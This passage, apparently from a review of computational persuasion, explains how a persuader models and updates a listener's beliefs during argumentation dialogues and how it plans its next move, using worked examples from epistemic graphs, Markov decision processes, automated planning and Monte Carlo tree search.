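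Some methods carry over to a new topic better than others. Ratings of arguments about tuition fees are no use for predicting views on arguments about vaccines, a relationship graph contains only arguments that someone has already used, and learned constraints cover only the statements in the survey. A language model can immediately give an estimate on almost any topic, but it will do so even when the estimate is poor. It would therefore be sensible to survey a few dozen people about some of the arguments and compare their answers with the model's estimates.

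A modeller will often learn more about a single listener by asking directly about one important argument than from a better survey. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, go further and learn the model of the person from the dialogue itself, revising it as the person responds. Data from other people are then most useful at the start, for choosing which argument to ask about and interpreting the first answer.

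## Updating the model during the dialogue

A model built from other people's answers is only a starting point, because the listener reveals more with each reply and may change their mind. To revise the model, the modeller has to decide what a reply shows about the listener, and then what it implies about beliefs it doesn't cover.

### What a move reveals

Suppose a parent tells the doctor that the flu vaccine contains a mercury compound (argument B in the vaccine example). The parent may believe this, may only have heard it somewhere, or may be saying it tactically, perhaps to end the conversation. In all three cases the parent knows B, so the doctor can add it to the list of arguments the parent knows. Whether to raise P(B) as well depends on how often people who don't believe B would mention it.

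For example, suppose the doctor thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the parent believes B, that 60 per cent of believers would mention it, and that 20 per cent of other parents would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a parent who mentions B believes it is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.67.

If the parent doesn't mention mercury, the chance falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48) = 0.25, so silence is also evidence. But if both groups were equally likely to mention mercury, the doctor would learn nothing about the parent's belief from whether the parent mentioned it.

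A program can avoid this inference by asking the user for a rating. *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs* (Hunter, Polberg and Potyka, 2018) describes dialogues in which the user responds to each argument A with a number x between 0 and 1, which the program records as the constraint p(A) = x. The program still has to assume that the rating is honest.

### When updating makes the result worse

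One might expect a persuader who learns from the listener's reactions to do at least as well as one who doesn't. Black and Hunter proved that this can fail. In their dialogues, the persuader asserts beliefs in a fixed order, and after each one the listener indicates only whether they are now convinced. The listener is honest and adds everything the persuader asserts to their own beliefs. The persuader's model is a list of positions, each a set of beliefs that the listener might hold. Black and Hunter compare three kinds of persuader:

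- An exhaustive persuader ignores the model and continues until there is nothing left to assert.
- A basic persuader adds each assertion to every position on the list, and gives up when no further assertions could convince a listener in any of those positions.
- A smart persuader does the same, but also deletes every position that does not fit the listener's reactions. If the listener is still unconvinced, for instance, the smart persuader deletes the positions in which they would have been convinced.

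If the listener's real position is on the list at the start, either all three persuaders succeed or all three fail. The only difference is that the smart persuader may abandon a hopeless dialogue sooner than the basic one, and the basic one sooner than the exhaustive one. If the real position is missing, the smart persuader can fail where the others succeed, but it never succeeds where they fail.

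In one of Black and Hunter's examples, the listener believes a and b, but the persuader's list of possible belief sets contains only {b, e}, {b, d} and {c}. The listener accepts the persuader's conclusion if the listener's beliefs are exactly {a, b, d}, {a, b, e}, {b, c} or {a, b, d, e}. Adding a belief can undo acceptance, as a counterargument does. The persuader plans to assert a and then e.

| Stage | Listener's beliefs | Basic persuader's list | Smart persuader's list |
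|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {a, b} | {b, e}, {b, d}, {c} | {b, e}, {b, d}, {c} |
| Persuader asserts a | {a, b} | {a, b, e}, {a, b, d}, {a, c} | {a, b, e}, {a, b, d}, {a, c} |
| Listener is unconvinced | {a, b} | {a, b, e}, {a, b, d}, {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Persuader asserts e | {a, b, e}, convinced | {a, b, e}, {a, b, d, e}, {a, c, e} | Has already given up |

The smart persuader correctly infers that the first two positions are wrong. This leaves only {a, c}, from which no further assertion leads to acceptance, so it stops one assertion too early. The basic persuader succeeds because it keeps planning for listeners who hold the first two positions, even though the actual listener holds neither.

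Even the basic persuader can give up when it could have succeeded. In another example, the listener has a belief that would complete the persuader's case, but the persuader has never heard of it. Both the basic and the smart persuader judge the dialogue hopeless and stop before asserting anything, but an exhaustive persuader who starts with the right belief succeeds at once.

The smart persuader could sometimes notice the error. If the listener's reactions rule out every position on the list, the list must have been wrong from the start, and the persuader should rebuild the model or keep talking. But in the table's example one position remains, so the persuader gets no such warning. A cautious modeller could lower the probability of positions that fit the reactions badly instead of deleting them.

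Black and Hunter's result is also limited because their persuaders use the model only to decide when to stop. A persuader who also used it to choose what to say could gain from updating it, as Ann does when she learns from Bob's first objection which kind of opponent he is.

### Trusting and sceptical listeners

Hunter, in *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2015), considers dialogues in which only the program presents arguments, and models the user with degrees of belief. The program has to predict how the user's beliefs change after each argument, and the prediction depends on the kind of listener. In their simplest form, the rules for two kinds might be:

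- **Trusting:** after hearing X, the listener believes X to degree 1 and every argument that X attacks to degree 0.
- **Sceptical:** the listener reacts in the same way, but only if they believe none of the arguments that attack X. Otherwise nothing changes.

Suppose a doctor wants to convince a parent of A, that the vaccine is safe. B is an objection to A, and C, that the children's version contains no mercury, counters B. The parent starts with P(A) = 0.2, P(B) = 0.8 and P(C) = 0.3. If the parent is trusting, the doctor only has to assert A. A sceptical parent ignores A because they believe B, so the doctor has to present C, which lowers P(B) to 0, and then repeat A.

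Under both rules, C alone leaves P(A) at 0.2 because it changes belief only in C and the argument it attacks. The first parent in the original dialogues behaved similarly, giving up the mercury objection but still rejecting the vaccine. The sceptical rule fits the second parent, who did not believe the doctor about C, only if the model includes an argument that attacks C, such as the private argument that doctors should not be trusted about vaccines.

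To apply either rule to a full belief distribution, the program can move the probability of each set that lacks X to the same set with X added. For example, a parent might give ∅ probability 0.1, {A} 0.5, {B} 0.2 and {A, B} 0.2. Raising belief in B to 1 this way leaves {B} with 0.3 and {A, B} with 0.7, so P(A) remains 0.7. Moving only half of the probability would raise P(B) from 0.4 to 0.7, which could represent a partly convinced listener.

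### The smallest change that fits

Trusting and sceptical rules refer only to attacks. With an epistemic graph, the modeller also has constraints that may link any of the listener's beliefs, and new information about one argument can make the old distribution violate them. Hunter and colleagues therefore choose, from the distributions that satisfy both the constraints and the new information, the one closest to the old distribution. If Γ is the set of constraints and Ψ the new information, the update is

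U(P, Γ, Ψ) = the P′ in Sat(Γ ∪ Ψ) with the smallest d(P, P′).

One option for the distance d is least squares:

d(P, P′) = Σ (P(E) − P′(E))², summing over every set E of arguments.

They also list postulates, which are properties that a reasonable update function should have:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness | There is at most one new distribution |
| Completeness | There is at least one if the new information is consistent with the constraints |
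| Success | The new distribution satisfies the new information |
| Epistemic consistency | The new distribution satisfies the constraints |
| Tautology | Information that is true of every distribution changes nothing |
| Contradiction | There is no result if the new information is inconsistent with the constraints |
| Representation invariance | Equivalent statements of the information give the same result |
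| Idempotence | Repeating an update changes nothing further |

Updates that minimise a distance, such as least squares, always have the last six properties. They also have the first two if every constraint and piece of information compares a weighted sum of probabilities with a number using ≤, ≥ or =.

Constraints that contain "or" can break uniqueness, because several values may be equally close to the old one. Suppose the model puts a listener's belief in A at 0.5, and the modeller learns that the listener holds a definite view, so the new value must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Both 0.3 and 0.7 are 0.2 away from the old value, so the modeller needs some other reason to choose between them. Strict inequalities can break completeness, because there may be no closest value. If the modeller learns only that the value is not 0.5, then 0.51 fits, but 0.501 is closer and 0.5001 is closer still.

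### Terry changes his mind twice

For Terry, the train passenger, A means that the train will arrive at 2 p.m., B that the service is normally late, C that the train is travelling slowly, and D that the app lists the train as on time. His constraints require P(A) to be between P(D) − 0.5P(B) − 0.5P(C) and 1 − 0.5P(B) − 0.5P(C), and P(B) to be at least 0.65.

Terry first checks the app, which lists the train as on time. Terry is also convinced that the train is moving at its usual speed. The new information is p(D) = 1 and p(C) = 0. The lower and upper bounds on P(A) are now both 1 − 0.5P(B). With P(B) still at 0.65, P(A) must be 1 − 0.325 = 0.675.

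Bad weather then slows the train, so p(C) = 1. The ceiling on P(A) falls to 1 − 0.325 − 0.5 = 0.175. If Terry is still certain of D, the floor is 1 − 0.325 − 0.5 = 0.175 as well, so the constraints allow P(D) to stay at 1. In the published least-squares result, however, it drops to 0.5:

| Stage | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D is certain and C is false | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
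| C is true, least squares over sets | 0.175 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C is true, least change argument by argument | 0.175 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The number falls because of the way the second update works. Hunter and colleagues suggest that Terry is no longer sure that the app's listing means the train will arrive on time, which would be a sensible reaction but does not cause the fall. After the first update, P(C) = 0, so all eight sets that contain C have probability 0. The second update has to move all the probability to those sets. The old distribution gives no reason to prefer one of them to another, and least squares spreads the probability as evenly as the constraints permit, so half goes to sets that contain D and half to sets that don't.

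If the model also included an argument unrelated to the train, such as "it is Tuesday", and Terry was certain of it, the second update would lower that belief to 0.5 too. Conditioning, the standard way of updating probabilities, would not help, because it requires dividing by the old probability of C, which is 0.

The last row of the table uses a different distance. Hunter and colleagues first minimise the total change in the beliefs in single arguments,

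Σ w(X) × |P(X) − P′(X)|,

where w(X) is a weight that the modeller chooses for each argument. Many distributions usually give the same beliefs in single arguments, so least squares then selects one of them. With equal weights, this two-stage method changes Terry's belief in D only if the constraints require it, and here they don't. (In the published run of this method, Terry learns only about D in the first step, but the final beliefs are the same.)

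### The choice of distance describes the listener

The methods can disagree even when no probability is 0. Suppose Terry starts from the same beliefs and learns only that D is certain. The constraints then require P(A) + 0.5P(B) + 0.5P(C) to rise from 0.875 to 1. The table includes a third method, which minimises the sum of the squared changes in single beliefs:

| What the update minimises | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
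|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes over sets | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Absolute changes in single beliefs | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Squared changes in single beliefs | 0.533 | 0.692 | 0.242 |

Least squares over sets predicts that Terry will be more inclined to think the train is running slowly after hearing that the app lists it as on time. Hunter and colleagues consider this hard to justify, so they introduced the two-stage method. Minimising absolute changes puts the whole adjustment on A, because raising A by 0.125 has the same effect as raising B or C by 0.25. With a weight above 2 on A, minimising the weighted changes would instead leave A alone and raise B or C. The weights therefore represent an assumption about which beliefs Terry gives up most readily.

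*Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* makes a similar case for comparing beliefs in single arguments. In its example, no arrow connects the arguments X and Y, and a listener gives ∅ probability 0.1, {X} 0.2, {Y} 0.3 and {X, Y} 0.4. The modeller learns that the listener is now certain of X. Least squares over sets lowers belief in Y from 0.7 to 0.6, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative distance, lowers it to 0.67. The paper considers both results counterintuitive because X and Y are unrelated, and its own method leaves belief in Y at 0.7.

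But X and Y are unrelated only in the graph. In the distribution, sets containing X have a total probability of 0.6 and sets containing both X and Y have 0.4, so conditioning on X also gives Y a probability of 0.67. If the distribution accurately describes how the listener's beliefs are related, 0.67 is the right prediction. The modeller should ignore it only if the sets' probabilities are a by-product of how someone filled in the distribution.

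An earlier example makes the difference larger. Two parents both have P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.5 for the vaccine arguments, but one never accepts both arguments together, and the other accepts either both or neither. Suppose the doctor refutes B, so that P(B) = 0, and the model has no constraints. The methods predict these new beliefs in A:

| Parent | Conditioning | Least squares over sets | Argument by argument |
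|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Accepts both or neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The method that gave the most natural result for Terry now predicts that neither parent will react. A modeller who uses it assumes that listeners change a belief only when a stated constraint forces them to, while one who conditions assumes that they follow through every connection between their beliefs, including unstated ones.

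### Answers that contradict the model

Hunter and colleagues also work through a dialogue with Morgan, the smoker who cared more about gaining weight than about anxiety. They set his belief in the advice to quit at

p(quit) = 1 − 0.6p(weight gain) − 0.2p(weight loss) − 0.2p(anxiety),

where the last three arguments are objections to quitting. When the program asks for his reasons, Morgan gives weight gain 0.875, weight loss 0 and anxiety 0.875, and his belief in quitting is then 1 − 0.525 − 0.175 = 0.3. Further constraints say that an objection and a reply to it cannot have beliefs that sum to more than 1. The updates then proceed as follows:

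1. The program suggests a healthy eating course, and Morgan believes this reply to degree 0.75. His belief in the weight-gain objection can be at most 0.25, so p(quit) rises to 0.675.
2. He believes the reply about yoga to degree 0.375, which limits the anxiety objection to 0.625 and raises p(quit) to 0.725.
3. He believes the reply about online counselling only to degree 0.125. This would allow the anxiety objection to be as high as 0.875, so nothing changes.

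The model thus predicts that Morgan accepts the advice while one objection still stands. However, at the start of the dialogue, before giving any reasons, Morgan rates the advice at 0.125, which the constraints do not allow. Under one of them, his beliefs in weight gain and weight loss cannot sum to more than 1, so p(quit) reaches its minimum of 0.2 when weight gain and anxiety are both at 1. By the contradiction postulate, the update should give no result, but the published table lists a belief of 0.25.

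Such conflicts are likely whenever a modeller takes constraints from other people's answers. Robin, who feared both gaining and losing weight, would violate the same constraint about the two objections. Hunter and colleagues suggest dropping a constraint that the listener's answers contradict, but leave a general method for revising constraints to future work. A small conflict like Morgan's may also come from a rough rating scale, in which case the program could use the nearest permitted value.

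### Scaling the ideal reaction

All the updates so far assume that the listener takes in the new information completely. Hunter and colleagues consider a program that encourages someone to exercise and begins by suggesting the gym. With an ordinary update, the program predicts that the user will agree with the suggestion to degree 1. But the user is tired and replies that they are not in the mood, so the prediction was badly wrong. The program could correct its model after the reply, but it would already have made the suggestion.

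Their solution is a delegated update, which passes part of the calculation to an ordinary update function and uses extra information, such as the time of day or the user's fatigue, to adjust the prediction. In the version that they develop most fully, the hypothesised update, the program first calculates the ideal reaction H with an ordinary update. It then moves each belief some fraction of the way towards H:

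new P(X) = P(X) + δ(X) × (H(X) − P(X)).

The program raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. A factor δ of 1 gives the ideal reaction, and 0 describes someone who does not change their mind. Values between 0 and 1 describe resistance, values above 1 describe unusual willingness to change, and negative values describe a backfire effect, in which the argument pushes the listener the other way. For the tired user, a factor of −0.6 lowers belief in the gym suggestion from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2.

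The formula can reproduce the reactions of all three parents in the vaccine dialogues. On the seven-point scale from 0 to 1, and with an ideal final belief of 1 in the vaccine's safety, the factors are:

| Parent | P(A) before | P(A) after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| Second | 1/6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.5 |

For the second parent, "even less convinced" here means "strongly disagrees". These factors only restate what happened, because some factor fits any change from a starting belief below 1. They can also mislead. The second parent's negative factor suggests a backfire effect, but he simply did not believe the doctor about mercury, and an argument he did believe might have moved him in the intended direction.

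To make predictions, the modeller needs a rule that sets the factors in advance. Hunter and colleagues describe three types.

**Coefficient-based rules** move each belief toward its ideal new value by the same fraction of the distance, with possible exceptions. For example, Peter is at a picnic and has overheard that John loves picnics, that John has hay fever, and that John has taken medicine for it. Peter treats these as three arguments for or against John enjoying the day, and his beliefs in them are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. He then sees John sneezing, with red eyes. Ideally, his beliefs would become 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, but Peter trusts his friends and is slow to draw conclusions. With a factor of 0.25, they become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. A selective version applies the factor only to arguments that the new information does not mention. Peter then fully accepts the evidence about hay fever, and his beliefs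 become 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7.

**Distance-based rules** reduce an argument's effect on arguments further away in the graph. In a debate about compulsory flu vaccination for healthcare staff, a politician wants to raise a colleague's belief in the opening claim from 0.1. She can present an argument that is two, four or six steps away from the claim. Without the reduction for distance, each would raise the belief by 0.9, to full belief. If the effect shrinks by a fifth with every step, this increase is multiplied by 0.8² = 0.64, 0.8⁴ = 0.41 or 0.8⁶ = 0.26, and the new belief is 0.68, 0.47 or 0.34. The closest argument is the best choice, and the only one that makes the colleague believe the claim.

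**Progress-based rules** change the factor as the dialogue goes on. For example, a student who likes junk food believes to degree 0.3 that he should stop eating it. His parents, coach and doctor all tell him to stop. With factors of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 for the three messages, his belief rises to 0.65 and then 0.685, but falls to 0.59 after the third message because it annoys him.

Hunter and colleagues take another set of progress-based factors from a study of Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The factors are 0.033, 0.051, 0.058, 0.053 and 0.0003 for the first five exchanges, and 0 after that. Five messages that each had an ideal effect of 1 would raise the student's belief from 0.3 to only 0.43.

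These figures come from success rates, which Hunter and colleagues acknowledge are not the same as a person's willingness to change. A success rate of 5.8 per cent may mean that about one person in seventeen changes their mind and the rest hardly move, but using it as a factor assumes that everybody moves 5.8 per cent of the way. A persuader who assumed this would never expect to convince anyone who starts at 0.3, even though some people in the forum discussions behind these figures did change their minds.

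### Postulates that no longer hold

Hunter and colleagues keep uniqueness and completeness as goals, since a persuader needs one prediction, but argue that the other postulates are often unrealistic for people:

- **Success** fails if the listener resists the new information. Peter's evidence called for a belief of 0.9 in the hay fever argument, but with a factor of 0.25 he reached only 0.3.
- **Epistemic consistency** fails if a change does not spread to related beliefs. Peter's constraints say that his beliefs in an argument and its attacker sum to 1, but under the selective rule they sum to 1.6.
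- **Contradiction** is unhelpful because people still react to information that conflicts with their other beliefs, and the model should predict how.
- **Tautology** and **idempotence** can fail because an empty answer may raise doubts, and repetition may strengthen a belief or cause irritation, as with the student.
- **Representation invariance** can fail for new information because people may understand one short statement but not an equivalent one with fifty clauses.

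Some failures of a postulate don't represent anything about the listener. Suppose someone adds p(A) ≥ 0, which is true of any belief, to Peter's new information, where A is that John will enjoy the picnic. Because the information now mentions A, the selective rule no longer protects that argument from the full change, and Peter's belief in it falls to 0.1 instead of 0.7. Hunter and colleagues have a version of the rule that avoids this problem by ignoring redundant statements.

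The hypothesised update also discards information about which beliefs go together, even with a factor of 1. Suppose a listener gives each of ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B} probability 0.25, and the modeller learns that p(A ∧ B) = 0.5. The ideal reaction is to give {A, B} and ∅ probability 0.5 each. But P(A) and P(B) are 0.5 in both distributions, so the formula, which uses only beliefs in single arguments, leaves the original distribution unchanged.

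### The cost of an update

Least squares over sets needs the full distribution, which has 8,192 probabilities for a 13-argument dialogue about student fees. Constraints that contain "or" require more computation because the computer must solve a separate problem for each combination of alternatives. Ten constraints with two alternatives each can produce 1,024 combinations.

*Polynomial-time Updates* identifies a class of problems in which the computer can update a probability labelling instead, with 13 numbers for the same dialogue. Each constraint and each piece of new information must be a linear inequality in the beliefs in single arguments, that is,

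c₁p(A₁) + … + cₙp(Aₙ) ≤ c₀.

All of Terry's constraints have this form, but p(A ∧ B) = 0 does not. The program finds the permitted labelling L′ that minimises

Σ (L(X) − L′(X))², summing over every argument X,

where L(X) is the old belief in X. This problem always has exactly one solution if the constraints are consistent, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

The paper also proves that, for any starting distribution, the shortcut gives the same beliefs in single arguments as a two-stage update of the full distribution, provided that the first stage uses this squared distance. According to the paper, the earlier method, which minimises absolute changes, probably has no similar shortcut. Switching from that method to the shortcut therefore also changes the predictions. When Terry learned only that D was certain, minimising squared changes in single beliefs raised his belief in C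 from 0.2 to 0.242, a smaller version of the effect that the two-stage method was meant to remove.

A hypothesised update adds little to the cost, since it needs only one multiplication per argument once the program has calculated the ideal reaction.

### Evidence from people

There is very little evidence about which update rule describes people best. Black and Hunter's results are mathematical proofs, and the examples of Terry, Morgan, Peter and the student are invented. Hunter and colleagues leave to future work how to find the right factors for a particular listener. They expect a program to learn these factors from earlier conversations with the same user and with similar people.

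*Polynomial-time Updates* comes closest to a test by reconstructing one participant's change in belief. In a study of student fees dialogues, the participant's belief in the opening argument went from 0 to 0.19. The paper assumes that the participant's belief in each attacked argument is 1 minus the average belief in its attackers. It also supposes that the participant reports beliefs of 0.08, 0.91, 0.975 and 0.95 in the four unattacked arguments. The updated model then gives 0.19 for the opening argument, which matches the data.

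However, this match does not test the distance. Once the four beliefs are fixed, the assumed constraints determine the other nine, so any rule that satisfies success and epistemic consistency would give 0.19. The constraints may still describe this participant well, but one person's final belief is weak support for them, and the paper presents the scenario as hypothetical.

A better test would use a case where the constraints leave some freedom. Researchers could recruit people whose answers fit Terry's constraints, tell them only that the app lists the train as on time, and ask again whether the train seems slow. Least squares over sets predicts an average rise of 0.16 in that belief, while the two-stage method predicts no change. The difference is about one step on a seven-point scale, so the experiment would need many participants and a control group that answers the same question twice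 without hearing about the app.

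## Choosing the next move

A belief model is useful to a persuader only if it changes what they say next. Suppose the health advisor from the first example thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the student fears gaining weight (objection 1) and a 40 per cent chance that the student fears losing weight (objection 2). Each objection has its own reply, and a student who hears the right one agrees to join the programme. Of the students who hear the wrong one first, half end the conversation and half stay, hear the other reply and agree.

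The advisor can lead with either reply or first ask what the worry is. If r is the risk that the question itself ends the conversation, the chances of success are:

- Reply 1 first: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- Reply 2 first: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7
- Asking first: 1 − r

Asking is therefore best if r is below 0.2. An advisor who had no estimate and picked a reply at random would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Using the estimate raises that by only 5 percentage points, while asking a risk-free question would raise it by 25.

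More generally, if the more likely objection has probability p, answering it first succeeds with probability (1 + p)/2, so asking is better only if r is below (1 − p)/2. This limit falls as the advisor becomes more certain of the student's worry, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.05.

This assumes the student answers truthfully. If a fraction e of students name the wrong worry, perhaps out of embarrassment, asking succeeds with probability (1 − r)(1 − e/2). At r = 0.1 and e = 0.2, that is 0.81, only slightly better than leading with reply 1.

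### Trees, decision rules and lotteries

A decision tree extends this calculation to longer dialogues. It has a decision node wherever the persuader chooses a move and a chance node wherever the listener replies, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete dialogue. The persuader gives every leaf a value and works backwards, taking the average at each chance node and the highest value at each decision node. The search with nested models works the same way, except that it predicts the listener's reply from the listener's own goals.

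Instead of taking the average, the advisor could prepare for the worst case, as Ann could with Bob. Asking first is then better whenever r is below 0.5, because either reply succeeds only half the time with the wrong student. At r = 0.3, asking first is better in the worst case, but reply 1 is better on average. The worst-case rule doesn't use the 60 and 40 per cent estimates, which is an advantage if the advisor has little confidence in them.

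Full trees quickly become too large. If two people have five arguments each and take turns to state one, there are 5! × 5! = 14,400 complete dialogues. With ten arguments each there are about 13 trillion.

A speaker can limit the work of choosing a move by looking only one assertion ahead. Hunter and Thimm did this with argumentation lotteries. *Planning for Persuasion*, by Black, Coles and Hampson, describes these as a way to find the expected utility of an assertion when the speaker is unsure which arguments and attacks the listener knows. The speaker assigns a probability to each argument graph the listener may have in mind and a value to each outcome, and assumes that the listener accepts arguments according to some acceptability semantics.

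For example, the doctor thought there was a 0.3 chance that a parent had heard about mercury in the flu vaccine. If the doctor says only that the vaccine is safe, the chance that the parent accepts this is 0.7. Suppose one parent in ten has heard about mercury and also distrusts doctors on the subject. If the doctor adds that the children's vaccine no longer contains mercury, only these parents reject the claim that it is safe, so the chance of acceptance rises to 0.9. But this calculation leaves out the parent's reply, including any new worry raised by the mention of mercury.

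### Planning a whole dialogue

Three other methods look ahead to the end of the dialogue. They need different information about the listener, and they handle problems of very different sizes:

| | Markov model | Automated planning | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information about the listener** | Probability of each reply in each situation | Probability of each set of arguments the listener may have | Range of likely beliefs in each argument, and preferences between concerns |
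| **Result** | A best move for every situation | A fixed sequence of moves, with the probability that it is certain to work | One move at a time |
| **Assumed behaviour** | Replies at random with the given probabilities | May use any available argument at any time | States some of the objections they believe, most important first |
| **Largest problem solved** | 8 arguments | 13 arguments | 119 arguments |

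All three also need the arguments and the attacks between them.

A Markov decision process describes a problem by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward. *Optimization of Probabilistic Argumentation With Markov Decision Models* (Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which part of the state is hidden. Both sides can see which arguments have been used, but the persuader cannot see which others the listener could still use. Every move that does not reach the goal carries a small penalty, which favours short dialogues.

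In one example, the persuader claims that e-sport is a sport. The listener objects either that it is not physical, with probability 0.8, or that the International Olympic Committee does not list it, with probability 0.2. The persuader can answer the first objection by saying that e-sport needs focus and makes people tired, or that not all sports are physical. The listener can defeat the first answer by pointing out that work is also tiring and is not a sport. Under the computed policy, the persuader therefore gives the second answer, and replies that chess is a sport if the listener then brings up the Olympic committee. If the listener says nothing more, the persuader can't tell whether the listener lacks that objection or has yet to raise it.

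This debate has only eight arguments, but the full model has about 4.3 billion states, because each of the 65,536 combinations of stated arguments and attacks can occur with any of 256 private states for each side. Hadoux and his co-authors made such problems manageable by removing whatever could not affect the decision, such as arguments that neither side could use. For a generated problem with six arguments, this cut the solving time from 1,313 seconds to 0.9. Eight arguments took 45 seconds, and nine exceeded the half-hour limit. They thought the approach was very unlikely to handle more than about a dozen arguments.

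One of their simplifications is risky with human listeners. It deletes any argument, such as the one about tiredness, that the listener could defeat with an unanswerable argument. The deletion is safe only if the listener knows and can make every possible move and has unlimited time. A listener who never thinks of the comparison with work might have accepted the deleted argument.

### When the listener may say anything

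The Markov model needs a probability for every reply, which a modeller rarely has for a new listener. Black and colleagues instead look for a sequence of moves that works whatever the listener chooses to say. The modeller supplies only the sets of arguments that the listener may have and a probability for each set. The method also allows for a listener who builds new arguments from what the persuader reveals.

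Their small example uses unnamed arguments, but one can fill it in with the smoking programme:

- **Goal:** You should join the programme.
- **Weight:** I would gain weight. (Attacks Goal.)
- **Diet:** The programme includes a course on healthy eating. (Attacks Weight.)
- **Cost:** I can't afford the programme. (Attacks Goal.)
- **Free:** Volunteers run the programme, so it costs nothing. (Attacks Cost.)
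- **Untrained:** Volunteers are not trained to teach people about diet. (Attacks Diet.)

The student has only Weight with probability 0.4, only Cost with probability 0.5, and both with probability 0.1. No student starts with Untrained, but any student who hears Free can infer Untrained. The advisor stops as soon as Goal is undefeated.

| Advisor's sequence | Students it is certain to persuade | Probability |
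|---|---|---|
| Goal and Diet | Those with only Weight | 0.4 |
| Goal, Diet and Free together | Those with only Cost | 0.5 |
| Goal and Diet, then Free if the student still objects | Those with only one objection | 0.9 |

The second sequence fails with students who worry only about weight, because it answers an objection they didn't raise and gives them an argument against the diet course. The third sequence uses Free only after a student mentions the cost. A student with both objections can still defeat the third sequence by using Untrained after hearing Free.

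Black and colleagues find such sequences by translating the dialogue into a planning problem, the task of finding actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. They run existing planning software repeatedly, requiring a higher probability each time, until no better sequence exists. The search is possible because it is restricted to fixed sequences. With eight arguments, there are 94,586 fixed sequences, but about 1.8 × 10^308 strategies that can depend on what the listener has said.

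The planner's average time to solve problems with 13 arguments ranged from 13 seconds to about four minutes. The best sequence was certain to work only about a quarter of the time in one family of 13-argument graphs, and about three quarters of the time in another. These figures are minimums because a sequence may also succeed when the listener fails to use the best objection. Allowing listeners to derive up to two new arguments lowered the average guaranteed success rate for one type of 11-argument graph from 0.66 to 0.47, so it can be a serious mistake to ignore what listeners can derive from an argument.

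Black and colleagues consider 13 arguments a realistic number, citing a study of 19 online debates that averaged 11 arguments each. But the persuader has to know every argument the listener might use, and there are usually many more of these. Black and colleagues also count a dialogue as successful if the goal is acceptable given everything said, even though a person like the first parent in the vaccine example may remain unconvinced.

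### Sampling dialogues instead of listing them

The tuition-fees program of Hadoux and colleagues has to choose among far more dialogues. Its two argument graphs, one for abolishing the fees and one for keeping them, contain 106 and 119 arguments, and users can pick several counterarguments at once. A user who sees an argument with four counterarguments has 17 possible responses: any of the 15 non-empty sets of counterarguments, a plain acceptance or a plain rejection. A user who sees two such arguments with different counterarguments has 289 possible responses.

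The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a sample of the possible dialogues and spends more time on the promising ones. It repeats four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current state of the dialogue, the program follows the tree it has built so far, choosing its own moves by a formula and simulating the user's replies, until it reaches a leaf.
2. **Expansion.** If the dialogue could continue from there, it adds the possible next states to the tree.
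3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the dialogue to the end without adding anything more to the tree.
4. **Backpropagation.** It calculates a reward for the finished dialogue and uses it to update the average of every node along the path.

When the time runs out, the program makes the move with the highest reward, waits for the real user's reply and starts again from the new state.

The formula used in selection, called UCB1, balances moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. In its standard form, it picks the move with the highest value of

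average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of simulations so far and n is the number that used this move. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has an average of 0.5 from 60 trials and another has 0.45 from 40. Their scores are 0.89 and 0.93, so the program tries the second move next, although it has done worse so far.

The quality of the search depends on the simulated user. For each argument the program makes, it draws the simulated user's belief in each counterargument from the beta mixtures that Hadoux and colleagues fitted to survey answers. The simulated user believes the counterarguments that score above 0.5 and ranks them by strength of belief and by how much the user cares about the subject of each. The program then picks a random number between zero and the number of believed counterarguments, and the simulated user states that many from the top of the list.

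The random number allows for people who keep objections to themselves, but how often they do so is an assumption of the method and isn't based on observed conversations. A simulated user with one objection stays silent half the time, and a user with three stays silent a quarter of the time.

### A reward for belief and concerns

At the end of each simulated dialogue, the program multiplies two numbers:

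reward = concern score × predicted belief in the persuasion goal.

To predict the belief, it first lowers belief in an argument if the user believes at least one objection to it. The new value is the initial belief multiplied by (1 − belief) for each objection. If the user no longer believes any of the objections by the end, the program restores part of what was lost:

final belief = lowered belief + k × (1 − lowered belief),

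where k is the product of (1 − final belief) over the objections.

In the chain C → B → A, the user's initial beliefs are 0.7 in C, 0.6 in B and 0.8 in A. B lowers belief in A to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and C lowers belief in B to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Belief in B stays at 0.18 because the user still believes C. The final belief in A is therefore 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.88, which is higher than the initial 0.8. Rahwan and colleagues had observed only a partial recovery, and Hadoux and colleagues wanted to reproduce that. Their worked example starts from the same beliefs and arrives at 0.71, but only because it also restores belief in B, which their definition does not permit. A program that followed the definition strictly could favour dialogues that bring out an objection just to answer it.

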